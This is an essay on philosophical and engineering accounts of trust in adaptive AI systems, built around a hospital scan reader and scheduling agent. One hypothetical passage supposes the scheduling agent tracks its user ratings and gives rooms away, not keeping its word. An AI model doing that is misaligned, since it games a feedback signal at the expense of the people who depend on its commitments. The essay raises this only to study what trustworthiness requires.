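# Trusting a machine, trusting it to act, and trust among machines: accounts of trust for systems that change

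## Three forms of trust and what makes a system adaptive

Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers study trust in machines but do not share a definition of it. They ask what people mean when they say they trust a machine, when that trust is warranted, and whether one machine can trust another. These questions are harder to answer when the machine is adaptive, meaning that its behaviour changes after people have begun to depend on it.

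Suppose a hospital's radiologists use a system that reads chest scans, and its maker retrains it every month on new images. A radiologist may say that she trusts the system, with no particular job in mind. She may also say that she trusts it to flag collapsed lungs, which leaves open whether she would trust it with a faint tumour. When the system flags an emergency, it passes the case to a scheduling agent, a separate program that accepts the flag and moves the patient up the queue for treatment without rechecking the scan.

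The example contains three relations: trusting a system, trusting a system to act, and trust among machines. Some people would not say that the scheduling agent "trusts" anything, since it only skips a check, but the word is convenient for now.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes this account from Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that a person who relies on an event needs only to plan on it and "work around the supposition" that it will occur. The person does not have to believe that it will. The entry adds, citing the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, that a person can rely on something while doubting that it will happen. So a radiologist who leaves the overnight scans to the system relies on it, even if she half expects it to miss one.

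Most philosophers think trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, but they disagree about what that factor is. People rely on a chair not to give way and on the weather not to turn twenty degrees colder, but many philosophers deny that this amounts to trusting the chair or the weather, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Some writers also accept a thinner sense of trust. In Paul Faulkner's predictive trust, the one who trusts (the trustor) relies on someone or something (the trustee) to do a thing and believes that the trustee will do it. The radiologist can trust the scan reader in this sense as easily as she trusts her car to start. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats the relation between trust and reliance as an open debate, and finds it unclear what "trusting" an AI system should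 mean beyond relying on it.

Reliance can also occur with little or no trust, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust." A radiologist under orders to work from the system's list may follow it while rereading every scan herself. Her rereading is a form of monitoring, because she spends time and attention checking the trustee's work.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustor must accept some vulnerability and rely on the trustee to be competent and willing. The idea of competence applies fairly easily to a machine that reads scans, since anyone with the right records can count how many collapsed lungs it finds. The idea of willingness is harder to apply, and much of the philosophical dispute about trusting machines is about whether they can be willing.

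Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, and neither guarantees the other. The encyclopedia calls trust well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy, and justified when the trustor has, for example, good evidence for it. Suppose the June retraining left the scan reader worse at finding collapsed lungs in children, and nobody has noticed. A radiologist who relies on the good results from the spring then has trust that is justified but no longer well-grounded.

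Engineers often use "trust" for both the attitude of trusting and the property of being trustworthy. Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010), in *Trustworthy organic computing systems*, divide trust into functional correctness, safety, security, reliability, credibility and usability. A philosopher would class all of these except credibility as trustworthiness, because they are qualities of the system. The definition of credibility begins with a belief in the ability and willingness of a cooperation partner.

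Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, distinguish more sharply between how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy a user thinks it is. On their reading of the European Union's AI Act, a system is trustworthy in a given setting to the extent that it keeps functioning correctly there, according to requirements its provider fixed in advance. This standard doesn't refer to motives, so a scan reader could meet it in full even if nobody can trust a machine in the richer sense.

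### How many places trust has

Philosophers also sort trust by how many terms it involves. In three-place trust, A trusts B to do X. In the usual example, you might trust your neighbour to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. In two-place trust, A trusts B, as when you simply trust your neighbour. One-place trust involves only the trustor. A junior doctor who believes whatever appears on any screen in the building is a trusting person in this sense.

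"I trust the scan reader" expresses two-place trust, and "I trust it to flag collapsed lungs" expresses three-place trust. Philosophers disagree about which form is basic, though most favour the three-place one. Chen analyses trust in AI as a relation with a named task, but grants that A may also trust B generally, without a particular action in mind.

Computer scientists have reached a similar point because a program that scores its partners must specify what each score measures. McCann, de Lemos and colleagues (2006), in *Can self-managed systems be trusted?*, argue that a service should have separate trust ratings for its performance and its numerical accuracy. A scan reader that returns every result within four seconds has earned trust for its speed, but it may still overlook a collapsed lung.

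Trust among machines involves a trustor, a trustee and a task, just as when the radiologist trusts the system to flag collapsed lungs. When the scheduling agent accepts the scan reader's urgent flags, however, the trustor is a program instead of a person. McCann and colleagues distinguish cases by who is observing. An outside user or system may assess whether the whole arrangement produces the right output, and can ignore its parts. A component may assess whether another component would make a useful provider, which is roughly the scheduling agent's position toward the scan reader. Or a component may have to decide whether another may use its services at all, as the scan reader must when a program requests a patient's images.

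McCann and colleagues leave open whether trust in a whole system is simply the sum of trust in its components. There is reason to doubt it. The radiologist might trust the scan reader and the scheduling agent, each on its own record, and still distrust the pair because a false alarm now moves patients around before anyone looks at it. Trust also does not pass automatically along a chain. Steghöfer and colleagues point out that if A trusts B and C trusts A, C can still distrust B. In the same way, a radiologist can trust the scheduling agent without trusting every source it accepts flags from.

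### The phrase "trust of, in, and among"

The computer scientist Douglas Lange brings these relations together in the wording of *Trust Of, In, and among Adaptive Systems* (Lange, 2010). He had earlier proposed a "boot camp" to prepare learning systems for deployment. The paper comes from the 16th Monterey Workshop, held in Redmond, Washington, from 31 March to 2 April 2010, and Springer published it in the revised proceedings in 2011. Its abstract names three problems.

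Organisations that run mission-critical or safety-related systems usually want very predictable and repeatable behaviour before they deploy anything. Adaptation conflicts with this, even though it can meet many of the newer demands on such systems. Service-oriented architectures, in which a program combines separate services, become more robust when they adapt, but they must then choose which of several services to trust for a particular need. Some adaptive systems can adapt only with their users' help or by observing them, and those users must come to trust that the system will be worth their time and energy.

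Lange's abstract does not pair each preposition with one of the problems, and the three forms drawn from the hospital are not his definitions.

The concern about users had a precedent in work Lange cites on CALO, an assistant program that adapted to the person it served. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied CALO's test users and identified eight themes that significantly affected how much they trusted it. They ran the study because there was little research on what makes users trust adaptive agents, and they expected few people to adopt such assistants without that trust.

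The phrase "trust of machines" also causes confusion, because it can mean either the trust that people place in machines or the trust that machines place in something else. One question at a symposium of AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, was what techniques would let machines develop trust in a human operator or another autonomous machine. In the hospital, that would mean a scan reader that gave more weight to one radiologist's corrections than to another's.

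### Four ways a system can change

*A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) defines adaptive systems as those that can change their behaviour while they are running. Traditional certification standards, such as DO-178B for aircraft software, work well in conservative fields because they rest on long experience with earlier systems. Rushby expected them to work less well where innovation outpaces that experience.

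The hospital's scan reader is not adaptive by Rushby's definition, because it behaves the same way all month and changes only when its maker installs a new version. But the radiologist has much the same problem as someone using a system that changes at runtime, because what she learned about the scan reader in May might be false in June. For questions of trust, it makes sense to count every change that happens after people begin to depend on the system. Such changes come about in at least four ways.

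A system may learn while in use. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes continuous updating, in which new data from ordinary practice flows back into the model in a constant loop of monitoring and updating. McCann and colleagues give an older example, an anomaly detector for embedded systems that builds new detectors for itself as it meets new faults. They would trust a single system to extend its own repertoire in this way, but they would not trust a network of systems to share new detectors unless a domain expert validated them first, because each system works in a different environment. Users see very little of such learning, since there may be no release date and each change may be too small to notice.

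In the hospital, the maker changes the system at intervals. The usual reason is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. This can happen when a hospital replaces its record-keeping software, or when wealthier people move into a poor district and bring a different pattern of disease. Hatherley distinguishes conventional updating, in which the maker checks for problems only occasionally and updates the system infrequently, from dynamic updating, in which monitoring is continuous but updates still arrive as separate events. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) classes retraining as a redesign of the system. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a maker can also change what a user gets without retraining the model, by revising a threshold, a data pipeline or the interface.

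A user may know that a system was updated without knowing what the update changed. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not guaranteed to be better. Answers can also differ between hospitals. If two hospitals retrain their copies on local data, a doctor who travels between them can get different answers on the same day from what looks like the same product.

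Stored memory can change a system's behaviour while the program and the model stay the same. Suppose the scheduling agent keeps notes on which flags were false alarms and how quickly each ward responded. After half a year it may handle a flag quite differently from how it did on its first day, though its version number is the same and the original test results nominally still apply. Steghöfer and colleagues describe trust between agents in similar terms. An agent starts with a default attitude toward a new partner, experience gradually replaces that default, and the trust decays if the two stop interacting. A user who can't open the agent's notes, or doesn't have time to read them, can detect such a change only from the agent's behaviour.

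Finally, a system may replace its own parts. Steghöfer and colleagues write about organic computing, a field that builds self-organising systems whose components and connections are not fixed in advance and so change while the system runs. Suppose the usual scan reader fails one night and another maker's product takes over, sending its flags in the same format. The scheduling agent keeps working, and the radiologist may never learn of the switch.

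McCann and colleagues use cash machines to distinguish visible changes from hidden ones. When fraud is high, a self-managing cash machine may lower the amount it will dispense, which customers notice at once. If its printer breaks, it may reconfigure itself and keep paying out, giving customers no reason to notice. McCann and colleagues argue that a change should not affect trust if the service and its quality stay the same. This is sensible for a cash machine, because the customer can count the notes. It is less reassuring for the substitute scan reader, which could deliver flags in the same form and at the same speed while missing a different set of collapsed lungs. The radiologist would need many cases, and a reason to compare them, to notice the difference.

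Even when somebody knows about a change, the person who depends on the system may not. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this happens. The change may not have been logged in a usable form. The record may sit in technical documentation or another department, where a clinician cannot get to it in the minutes she has to decide. Or she may have the record but be unable to use it because it was written for engineers. Announcing every change would not help, since users would get too many notices to follow. The law does not settle what users should be told either. Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A system retrained every month could therefore remain the same system in law even though it now gives the radiologist a different answer for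 the same scan.

There are three rival views of trust. The first holds that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, and that it is a category mistake to speak of trusting an artefact. The second holds that people can trust things other than persons. The third holds that trust is simply reliance with less checking. Defenders of these views disagree about whether trusting a system is more basic than trusting it to do something, whether trust can survive a change in the system, and whether a machine like the scheduling agent can itself trust.

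## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Suppose the scan reader misses a collapsed lung overnight. The radiologist may be upset and stop using it. But if a colleague had promised to reread the overnight scans and had gone home early, she would also have a complaint against him. Philosophers who deny that anyone can trust a machine base a four-step argument on this difference.

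1. A person who trusts is open to betrayal, while a person who merely relies is open only to disappointment.
2. Only something with certain motives or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines have no such motives or commitments.
4. So people can rely on machines, but they cannot trust them.

The first step goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that those who trust can be betrayed, "or at least let down", and not just disappointed. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, uses vulnerability to betrayal as a test for trust. She admits to using the word in a somewhat technical sense, since people don't ordinarily speak of betrayal over small things. She holds that a failure of trust is conceptually different in kind from a failure of reliance, even if it feels much the same to the person who suffers it. Philosophers who treat trust as an estimate of risk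 don't accept this step.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Philosophers give different accounts of what makes betrayal possible, and some of these are harder for machines to satisfy than others.

### What makes betrayal possible

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on goodwill. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill toward them. Baier also considers shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves. They may keep buying because they think new security guards will frighten off the poisoner, which is reliance on fear. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits while trusting him to want his customers unharmed. Baier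 first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Much like Kant's neighbours, the radiologist can plan her morning around the scan reader, but it has neither goodwill nor ill will toward her.

Richard Holton showed that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but he doesn't trust her, and he would have no grounds to feel betrayed if she kept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton holds that trusting someone means relying on her while taking a "participant stance" toward her. The trustor treats her as a person who is responsible for what she does, and is ready to feel betrayed if she fails.

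For Holton, trust differs from reliance in the trustor's attitude, and people can take that attitude toward almost anything. A radiologist could scold the scan reader and resent it. To rule this out as trust, the argument needs the further claim that the attitude is a mistake when its object isn't responsible for anything.

Karen Jones once held a version of the goodwill account, but she came to think that "goodwill" was either too narrow, if it meant friendly feeling, or so broad that it covered any decent motive. On her later account, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a person is trustworthy to someone in some domain if she is competent there and would treat his counting on her as a compelling reason to act, though one that other reasons could outweigh with difficulty.

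Jones asks why people need a concept of trust when they already have reliance. A river can't anticipate the people who build embankments against it. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do. A person can also recognize that someone else's plans depend on her, and act for that reason. Jones thinks "trustworthy" exists to pick out this human ability, since "reliable" describes rivers and clocks well enough. A frightened employee who carefully tracks what his boss expects only to avoid punishment isn't exercising this ability, because the boss's dependence on him no longer moves him once the threat is gone.

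In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al applies Jones's account to machines. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives her an extra reason to keep a secret. But expecting a car to keep going does not make it less likely to break down, and YouTube's algorithm does not recommend better videos to people who trust it.

On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. If Hawley's partner counts on her to cook every night but knows that she has never committed to it, he relies on her without trusting her to do it. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, and a job can impose them. The trusted person need only act in line with the commitment, whatever their motive.

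Andrew Kirton objected with the case of a sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water, so the sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed even though they had kept their commitment.

Russell Hardin's account requires the least of the trustee. On his "encapsulated interest" view, a trustworthy person wants to keep a relationship going, and so has a selfish reason to take the other party's interests into account. The usual objection uses the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He meets Hardin's condition, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why he treated them well. Jones bases her objection on an example that Hardin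 himself takes from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant, Trifonov, is dependable only while he has an interest in keeping an arrangement going. He and an army officer profit from the use of army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

A scan-reading system fails even Hardin's test because it has no interest in keeping the hospital as a customer, although its maker has that interest at least until the contract ends.

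### Ryan's argument about AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. The paper sorts accounts of trust into three families. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the trustee will perform. On the affective account, the trustor expects the trustee to act from goodwill, and on the normative account, to do what it ought to do.

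All three accounts require the trustor to be confident in the trustee, to believe it competent and to be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan thinks people can meet these conditions with AI. They can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, they can be right about its competence, and it can hurt them. The affective and normative accounts also require that the trustee be able to betray the trustor and have a suitable motive, and he thinks AI does not meet these conditions.

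AI meets every requirement of the rational account, but Ryan says that what this account calls trust is really reliance. He draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgments about how reliable something is, but nobody expects them all to place their trust in the same way. People also sign peace treaties with those who have broken earlier agreements, which would make little sense if trust depended only on past conduct.

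Ryan argues that AI can't be trusted on the affective account because it feels nothing. Programmers can make a system imitate concern, but it doesn't care about its decisions and can't be moved by knowing that someone is counting on it. Ryan restricts this claim to narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. The scan reader is narrow. A present-day chat model is much less so, since people use it for almost anything, but an argument about feeling doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do.

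On the normative account, a trustee must be something that people can properly blame. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker is still responsible for a crash when the car's software made the decision. He warns that calling the software trustworthy excuses the people who built it. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it does not prove that a machine could never share responsibility with its maker, since an employer can be liable for what an employee did while the employee is also at fault.

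Ryan's best example of the difference between betrayal and disappointment is a thought experiment by Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot. He tells it to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses, since its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani says he would feel let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to say Johnny-Bot had betrayed him, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan counts this as disappointment. But Baier also uses "let down" for what can happen to people who trust, so the example is a less clear case of disappointment than Ryan suggests.

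Ryan doesn't object to trusting the people and organisations behind a system. Tavani and Jeff Buechner had proposed that people can trust whole networks of humans, organisations and programs, such as an auction on eBay. Ryan answers that bidders trust the company to deal with fraud and treat them fairly, but rely on its website and algorithms to work. Buechner and Tavani also describe a passenger who resents an airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of its staff. If the passenger trusted the airline, Ryan sees no reason to extend that trust to a program the airline uses. He would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or drop it.

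Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes a similar argument about medicine. He says AI systems can be reliable but can't be trustworthy, so he sees merit in the worry that they will affect trust between patients and clinicians. He argues that when a patient trusts a clinician, the clinician becomes morally obliged to do what the patient has entrusted to her. The scan reader can't have obligations, however accurate it is. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents would allow a medical system to be trustworthy. Hatherley's conclusion therefore depends on which accounts he starts from, as does Ryan's.

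### Trust between people, with a machine in the middle

Recent work has taken up the claim that trust in AI is really a relation between people. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise the European Union's framework and similar ones for treating trust as something that developers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They propose understanding trust in AI as trust in the relationships it mediates. Anyone who uses a system has an indirect relationship with its developers, the organisation that deployed it and the lawmakers who regulate it. Designers who encourage users to become too attached to a chatbot fail to treat them with honesty and respect.

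Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They want developers to work with communities throughout a system's life, and give examples from healthcare and education. They also discuss Cornelius Ewuoso's claim that opaque medical systems leave gaps in communication between patient, clinician and machine, in accountability, and in patients' ability to make informed decisions. Explaining the system's output reduces these gaps but does not close them, so developers should also record whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into the system.

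This gives the radiologist somebody to trust, but she may not have much of a relationship with them. If the hospital bought the scan reader off the shelf, she has probably never met anyone who worked on it. Amugongo and colleagues would say this needs to change.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* gives an example of why the people using a system matter. An insurer uses a system to estimate customers' risk of future illness and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. A customer may still be right to distrust it, because the insurer makes money when the system overestimates her risk. If a clinic used the same program to decide whom to invite for screening, she might have no objection. She distrusts what the insurer will do with the score, and no improvement to the program would change that.

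### Strangers and companies

If the argument rules out machines, it may also rule out people we trust every day. Baier says we trust strangers to give us honest directions and enemies not to shoot when we raise a white flag. Critics object that we seldom presume goodwill in such cases. Baier's definition allows for "perhaps minimal good will", and others suggest we presume only that a stranger is committed to common decency. Either answer works for strangers, because a stranger has motives and can make commitments even if we know nothing else about her.

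Companies are a more serious problem. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) discusses the anger at the oil company BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which its negligence killed eleven workers. Some philosophers argue that to be angry in this way is to demand that the wrongdoer feel the pain it has caused. A company feels nothing, so on their view anger at BP is more like anger at a broken machine. Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group the way they trust a person. Bennett agrees with her that resentment toward companies may be out of place, but thinks people can still trust them.

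Ryan says that AI can't be trusted on the affective account because it has no feelings, but he then moves the trust to organisations, which have no feelings either. He could reply that trusting a company means trusting the people in it. Bennett gives two reasons to doubt this. People can stay confident in an institution when its staff changes, or when they know nothing about its staff. They can also distrust an institution whose members are all decent, because they expect its bureaucracy to thwart those members. Ryan could instead reply that normative commitments are enough for a company to be trusted, even without feelings. That seems the better answer, but then a machine's lack of feelings no longer settles whether anyone can trust it.

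Al takes a middle position, arguing that institutions and animals can be trustworthy if they respond to trust. A hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect.

### A machine that keeps its commitments

Bennett says that, on a commitment account, a trustee must be able to make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. He argues, without assuming that companies have minds, that they can do all three. A firm that chooses to run a factory commits itself to obeying the pollution rules, and it can work out what those rules require. A trade union can respond when its members argue with it about strategy.

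The scan reader falls far short of this standard. The scheduling agent might come closer, especially if it runs on a language model. Suppose it tells a surgeon that it will hold an operating theatre for her until four o'clock. It records the hold, turns down other requests for the room, and reconsiders when a doctor explains that another patient can't wait. It seems to act on a commitment and respond to reasons.

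It is less clear that the scheduling agent's commitment is its own. If the room is gone at half past three, the surgeon will complain to the hospital, and the hospital may complain to the agent's maker. BP can sign a contract and pay damages, but nobody can sue the agent, and it has nothing to lose if the commitment is broken. On this reading, the commitments are the hospital's, and the agent announces them much as a printed timetable announces a railway's.

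Hawley's definition does not obviously exclude the agent, because it requires only a commitment and conduct that meets it. But according to Bennett, Hawley also held that we take the participant stance toward those we trust, and so regard them as responsible. She would probably have said that the surgeon trusts the hospital but only relies on the agent. Bennett's own version does not require that stance, but it does require the trustee to act because of its commitment, so he would want to know why the agent turned the other requests away.

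Jones's account suggests a way to find out. Suppose the surgeon tells the agent that she has cancelled a clinic because of the booking, and the agent then becomes less willing to give the room away. This could be the responsiveness that Jones describes. Or the agent could be like the frightened employee, having only learned that people rate it badly when they lose a room after mentioning a cancelled clinic. The hospital could look at cases in which keeping the room would lower the agent's rating. If the agent gave the room away in those cases, it was tracking its rating. If it kept its word, defenders of the argument would have to say what it still lacked. They might say that it doesn't understand that the surgeon depends on it, or that it feels nothing, but Jones's definition of trustworthiness does not mention feeling.

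So the third step of the argument is secure for the scan reader, but less so for an agent that can make a promise, remember it and explain why it broke the promise.

### People who feel betrayed

People sometimes react as though a machine had betrayed them. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. The episode is better evidence that users felt grief than that they felt betrayed by the model, since much of the anger was about OpenAI's decision.

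People also direct moral anger at things that are not persons. Bennett reports that Pouryousefi and Tallant used data on attitudes toward British banks to argue that anger at the banks, as opposed to the bankers, is common. If people can resent a bank, some may plausibly resent a chatbot too.

Defenders of the argument can accept all this and reply that the feeling is misplaced. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* compares trust to fear and shame, which fit some situations and not others. Fear fits danger, but someone afraid of the dark in her own bedroom feels real fear of something harmless. Likewise, a person could feel betrayed by a chatbot that was never able to betray her. Al allows that a driver might want to blame Google Maps for sending him the wrong way, but says it makes no sense to blame a system for failing at something it can't do. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that we can have "quasi-trust"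 in machines that appear to us as social beings. Ryan calls this misplaced trust and worries that it deceives people about what the machines can do.

The reply is sound, but it weakens the first step of the argument, which drew its force from the observation that people feel betrayed by friends and not by cars. If feeling betrayed by a machine isn't evidence that it can betray us, then the lack of such feelings toward cars is weak evidence that they can't. The argument then depends entirely on its second step, a separate account of which things can betray people. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further and argues that objects really can betray us.

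The first step is also hard to reconcile with some cases of trust between people. Parents may leave teenagers alone in the house, half expecting a party, because they hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. If the party happens, the parents are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed, although they did, in a way, trust their children. In *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett argues that trust can fail in ways that hurt as much as betrayal even when nobody has done anything wrong. He thinks that trusting someone means expecting her to act from a commitment, which may be to a project or another person and need not be a moral duty. If that commitment fades, the person who trusted her may have no one to blame.

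Bennett's account partly fits the people who mourned GPT-4o, because it treats the pain of a failed attachment as serious even when no one is to blame. But the account doesn't help the model qualify as a trustee, because a trustee must still have a commitment and act on it.

### When the maker can change the machine

If people can only rely on the scan reader, any trust involved must go to whoever controls it. With an ordinary instrument such as a thermometer, this trust matters little after the sale, because the maker can no longer alter the readings. The maker of the scan reader can change its readings with each monthly update, so the radiologist remains vulnerable to the maker for as long as she uses it. To rely on each new version before she has seen much of its work, she needs some confidence in how the maker tests updates and responds when one goes wrong.

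Baier's account fits this relation well. She describes trust as letting someone else look after a thing we care about, with some discretion over how to do it, and she points out that people can abuse that discretion while meaning well. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better is untrustworthy in this way. Similarly, a maker that retrains the scan reader to catch more faint tumours, and accepts slightly worse results on collapsed lungs, may sincerely believe that it has improved the product. But if the hospital bought the system to find collapsed lungs, the maker has abused its discretion.

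Adaptation also complicates one of Al's reasons for directing trust and blame at developers. He says that blame can change how a friend behaves but not how Google Maps chooses routes. That isn't quite true of a system that learns from its users. If the radiologist marks a missed lung as an error and the maker trains the scan reader on her correction, her complaint may well change what the scan reader does. This effect depends on the maker, who chose to collect corrections and train on them and could stop at any time.

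To protect itself, the hospital could write conditions into the contract, such as notice before each update, test results for children's scans, and the right to keep the old version for three months. These would make it safer to rely on the maker. But the more a trustor monitors and constrains a trustee, the less she trusts it, at least past a certain point. A hospital that secured all these conditions, and checked each month that the maker was meeting them, would have very little left to trust the maker with.

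## The view that trust does not need a person as its object

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects as well as other people. A climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope wants to know whether that rope is sound after years of use. She may think highly of the company that made it and still leave the rope at home, so her question is not about the company, as it would have to be if people could trust only other people. Nguyen accepts Baier's idea that trust leaves people open to betrayal, but he denies that only something with motives or commitments can betray them.

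### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

A beginning climber depends on her rope for her life. She may believe that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying. In Nguyen's terms, she relies on the rope but does not yet fully trust it. He describes an exercise that Arno Ilgner uses to train climbers to get past this worry. They climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off, over and over, until falling bores them, and then do the same from slightly higher. Each fall adds to the evidence that the rope holds, but they trust it only when they stop thinking about it and can give all their attention to the climb.

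For Nguyen, trusting something to do a job is an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude consists of two dispositions. The climber is disposed to accept at once that the rope will hold, and to turn aside questions about whether she should. Nguyen models this on Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let anything deflect her. The attitude can be shaken, but it takes more to make the climber reconsider than it would to lower her opinion of a rope she had no settled view about.

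People can hold this attitude toward a thing while asking general questions about it. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable human memory is and admits that her own is no exception. She still trusts her memory if she acts on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment without wondering whether it is right. Nguyen describes distrust as an attitude of active questioning, with a neutral state between trust and distrust. He trusts the pavement and distrusts icy ground. He is neutral toward an ordinary hiking path, where he may walk for a while without thinking about his footing but does not resist questioning it when the path gets bumpy.

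People need such an attitude because they don't have the time or attention to check everything they depend on. They already treat their own memory and hands this way, and Nguyen thinks that when they trust something outside themselves, they treat it the same way. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online. In the shop he buys whatever is on it, without asking who added an item or whether it should be there. The list directs him almost as his own memory would, and in this sense he has made it part of his agency, his capacity to think and act.

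Nguyen also explains betrayal this way. Someone whose memory begins to fail may feel betrayed by it, although it never promised her anything and has no goodwill to withdraw. She had built it into everything she does, and it has stopped working as a part of her. Nguyen says he would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed, because he had integrated the car into his own movements. He also points out that people can break commitments to us without betraying us. If his university's payroll staff let him down, he might be furious, but he wouldn't feel betrayed, because he was never close to them.

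Nguyen calls the reaction to a failing part "alienation", and describes it as a type of betrayal or at least something close to it. If alienation is only close to betrayal, Ryan could accept everything Nguyen says about ropes and reply that Nguyen has described a deep form of reliance, not trust.

Nguyen's best evidence against this reply comes from trust between people. Another driver once lost control and hit his car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen thought no worse of other drivers' goodwill and relied on them as much as before, but he could not stop being suspicious of them. He had lost something that most people would call trust, but that accounts based on goodwill or commitment do not describe. His toddler, who eats whatever he hands over, trusts him without attributing any commitment to him. If trusting a driver or a parent partly means not questioning them, it seems arbitrary to give that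 attitude another name when its object is a rope. Nguyen does not want to replace the other accounts. He thinks cooperating with people and ceasing to question things are two ways of extending what one can do, and that "trust" covers both.

The radiologist might come to trust the scan reader much as a climber comes to trust a rope. In her first weeks she rereads every scan, and the system's results keep matching hers. After some months she goes straight to the flagged cases. She also assumes that an unflagged scan isn't urgent, just as Nguyen assumes from a silent calendar that he has nowhere to be. She can argue at a conference about the weaknesses of medical AI and still trust the system if she acts on its results the next morning. If it then misses a collapsed lung, she may feel more as though her own eyes had failed her than as though a colleague had broken a promise.

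### What an artefact ought to do

A climber can have an unquestioning attitude toward a rotten rope, so Nguyen's account of trusting must be paired with an account of what deserves trust. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Someone is trustworthy to pick up the children from school to the extent that she is disposed to meet her obligation to pick them up. If we call her trustworthy without naming a task, we mean that she is close enough to being fully disposed to meet her obligations on enough of the tasks that matter in the conversation. A doctor's patients and her hospital's managers may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.

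Simion and Kelp argue that a machine can have obligations, which it gets from its functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so kept earlier generations alive, which explains why there are still hearts. So there is a way a heart should work, and a heart can malfunction. Artefacts can also get functions from their designers. A scan reader whose function is to find collapsed lungs ought to find them when it is working normally and receives the kind of scan it is meant for. It is trustworthy in this respect to the extent that it is disposed to do so. It does not need goodwill, and it would not violate any obligation by being left unused.

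Simion and Kelp considered basing their account on Hawley's commitments instead, with the designer's plan supplying the commitments. They rejected this because the plan itself can be bad. Suppose the plan for a cancer-detection program leaves out the ability to recognise the simplest tumours. A program that did everything in the plan would count as fully trustworthy on this account, but they think it ought to recognise those tumours because of the kind of thing it is.

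J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that the account counts too many systems as trustworthy. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching. It could be perfectly disposed to do this while also spreading conspiracy theories, and most people would not call such a system trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024) answer in *Trustworthy AI* that the system is trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that their account is primarily about trustworthiness at particular tasks. This is a fair answer, but it means that a user has to know a system's function to learn much from hearing it called trustworthy. A viewer may want to be well informed, for example, but the recommender's function isn't to inform her.

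### Can a tool have obligations?

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, doubt that a tool can have the commitments or obligations that would make it trustworthy. They say that people can rely on an alarm clock to wake them or a belay rope to hold them, but that trusting or distrusting something means treating it as a person. They raise the doubt in a footnote and do not argue for it at length.

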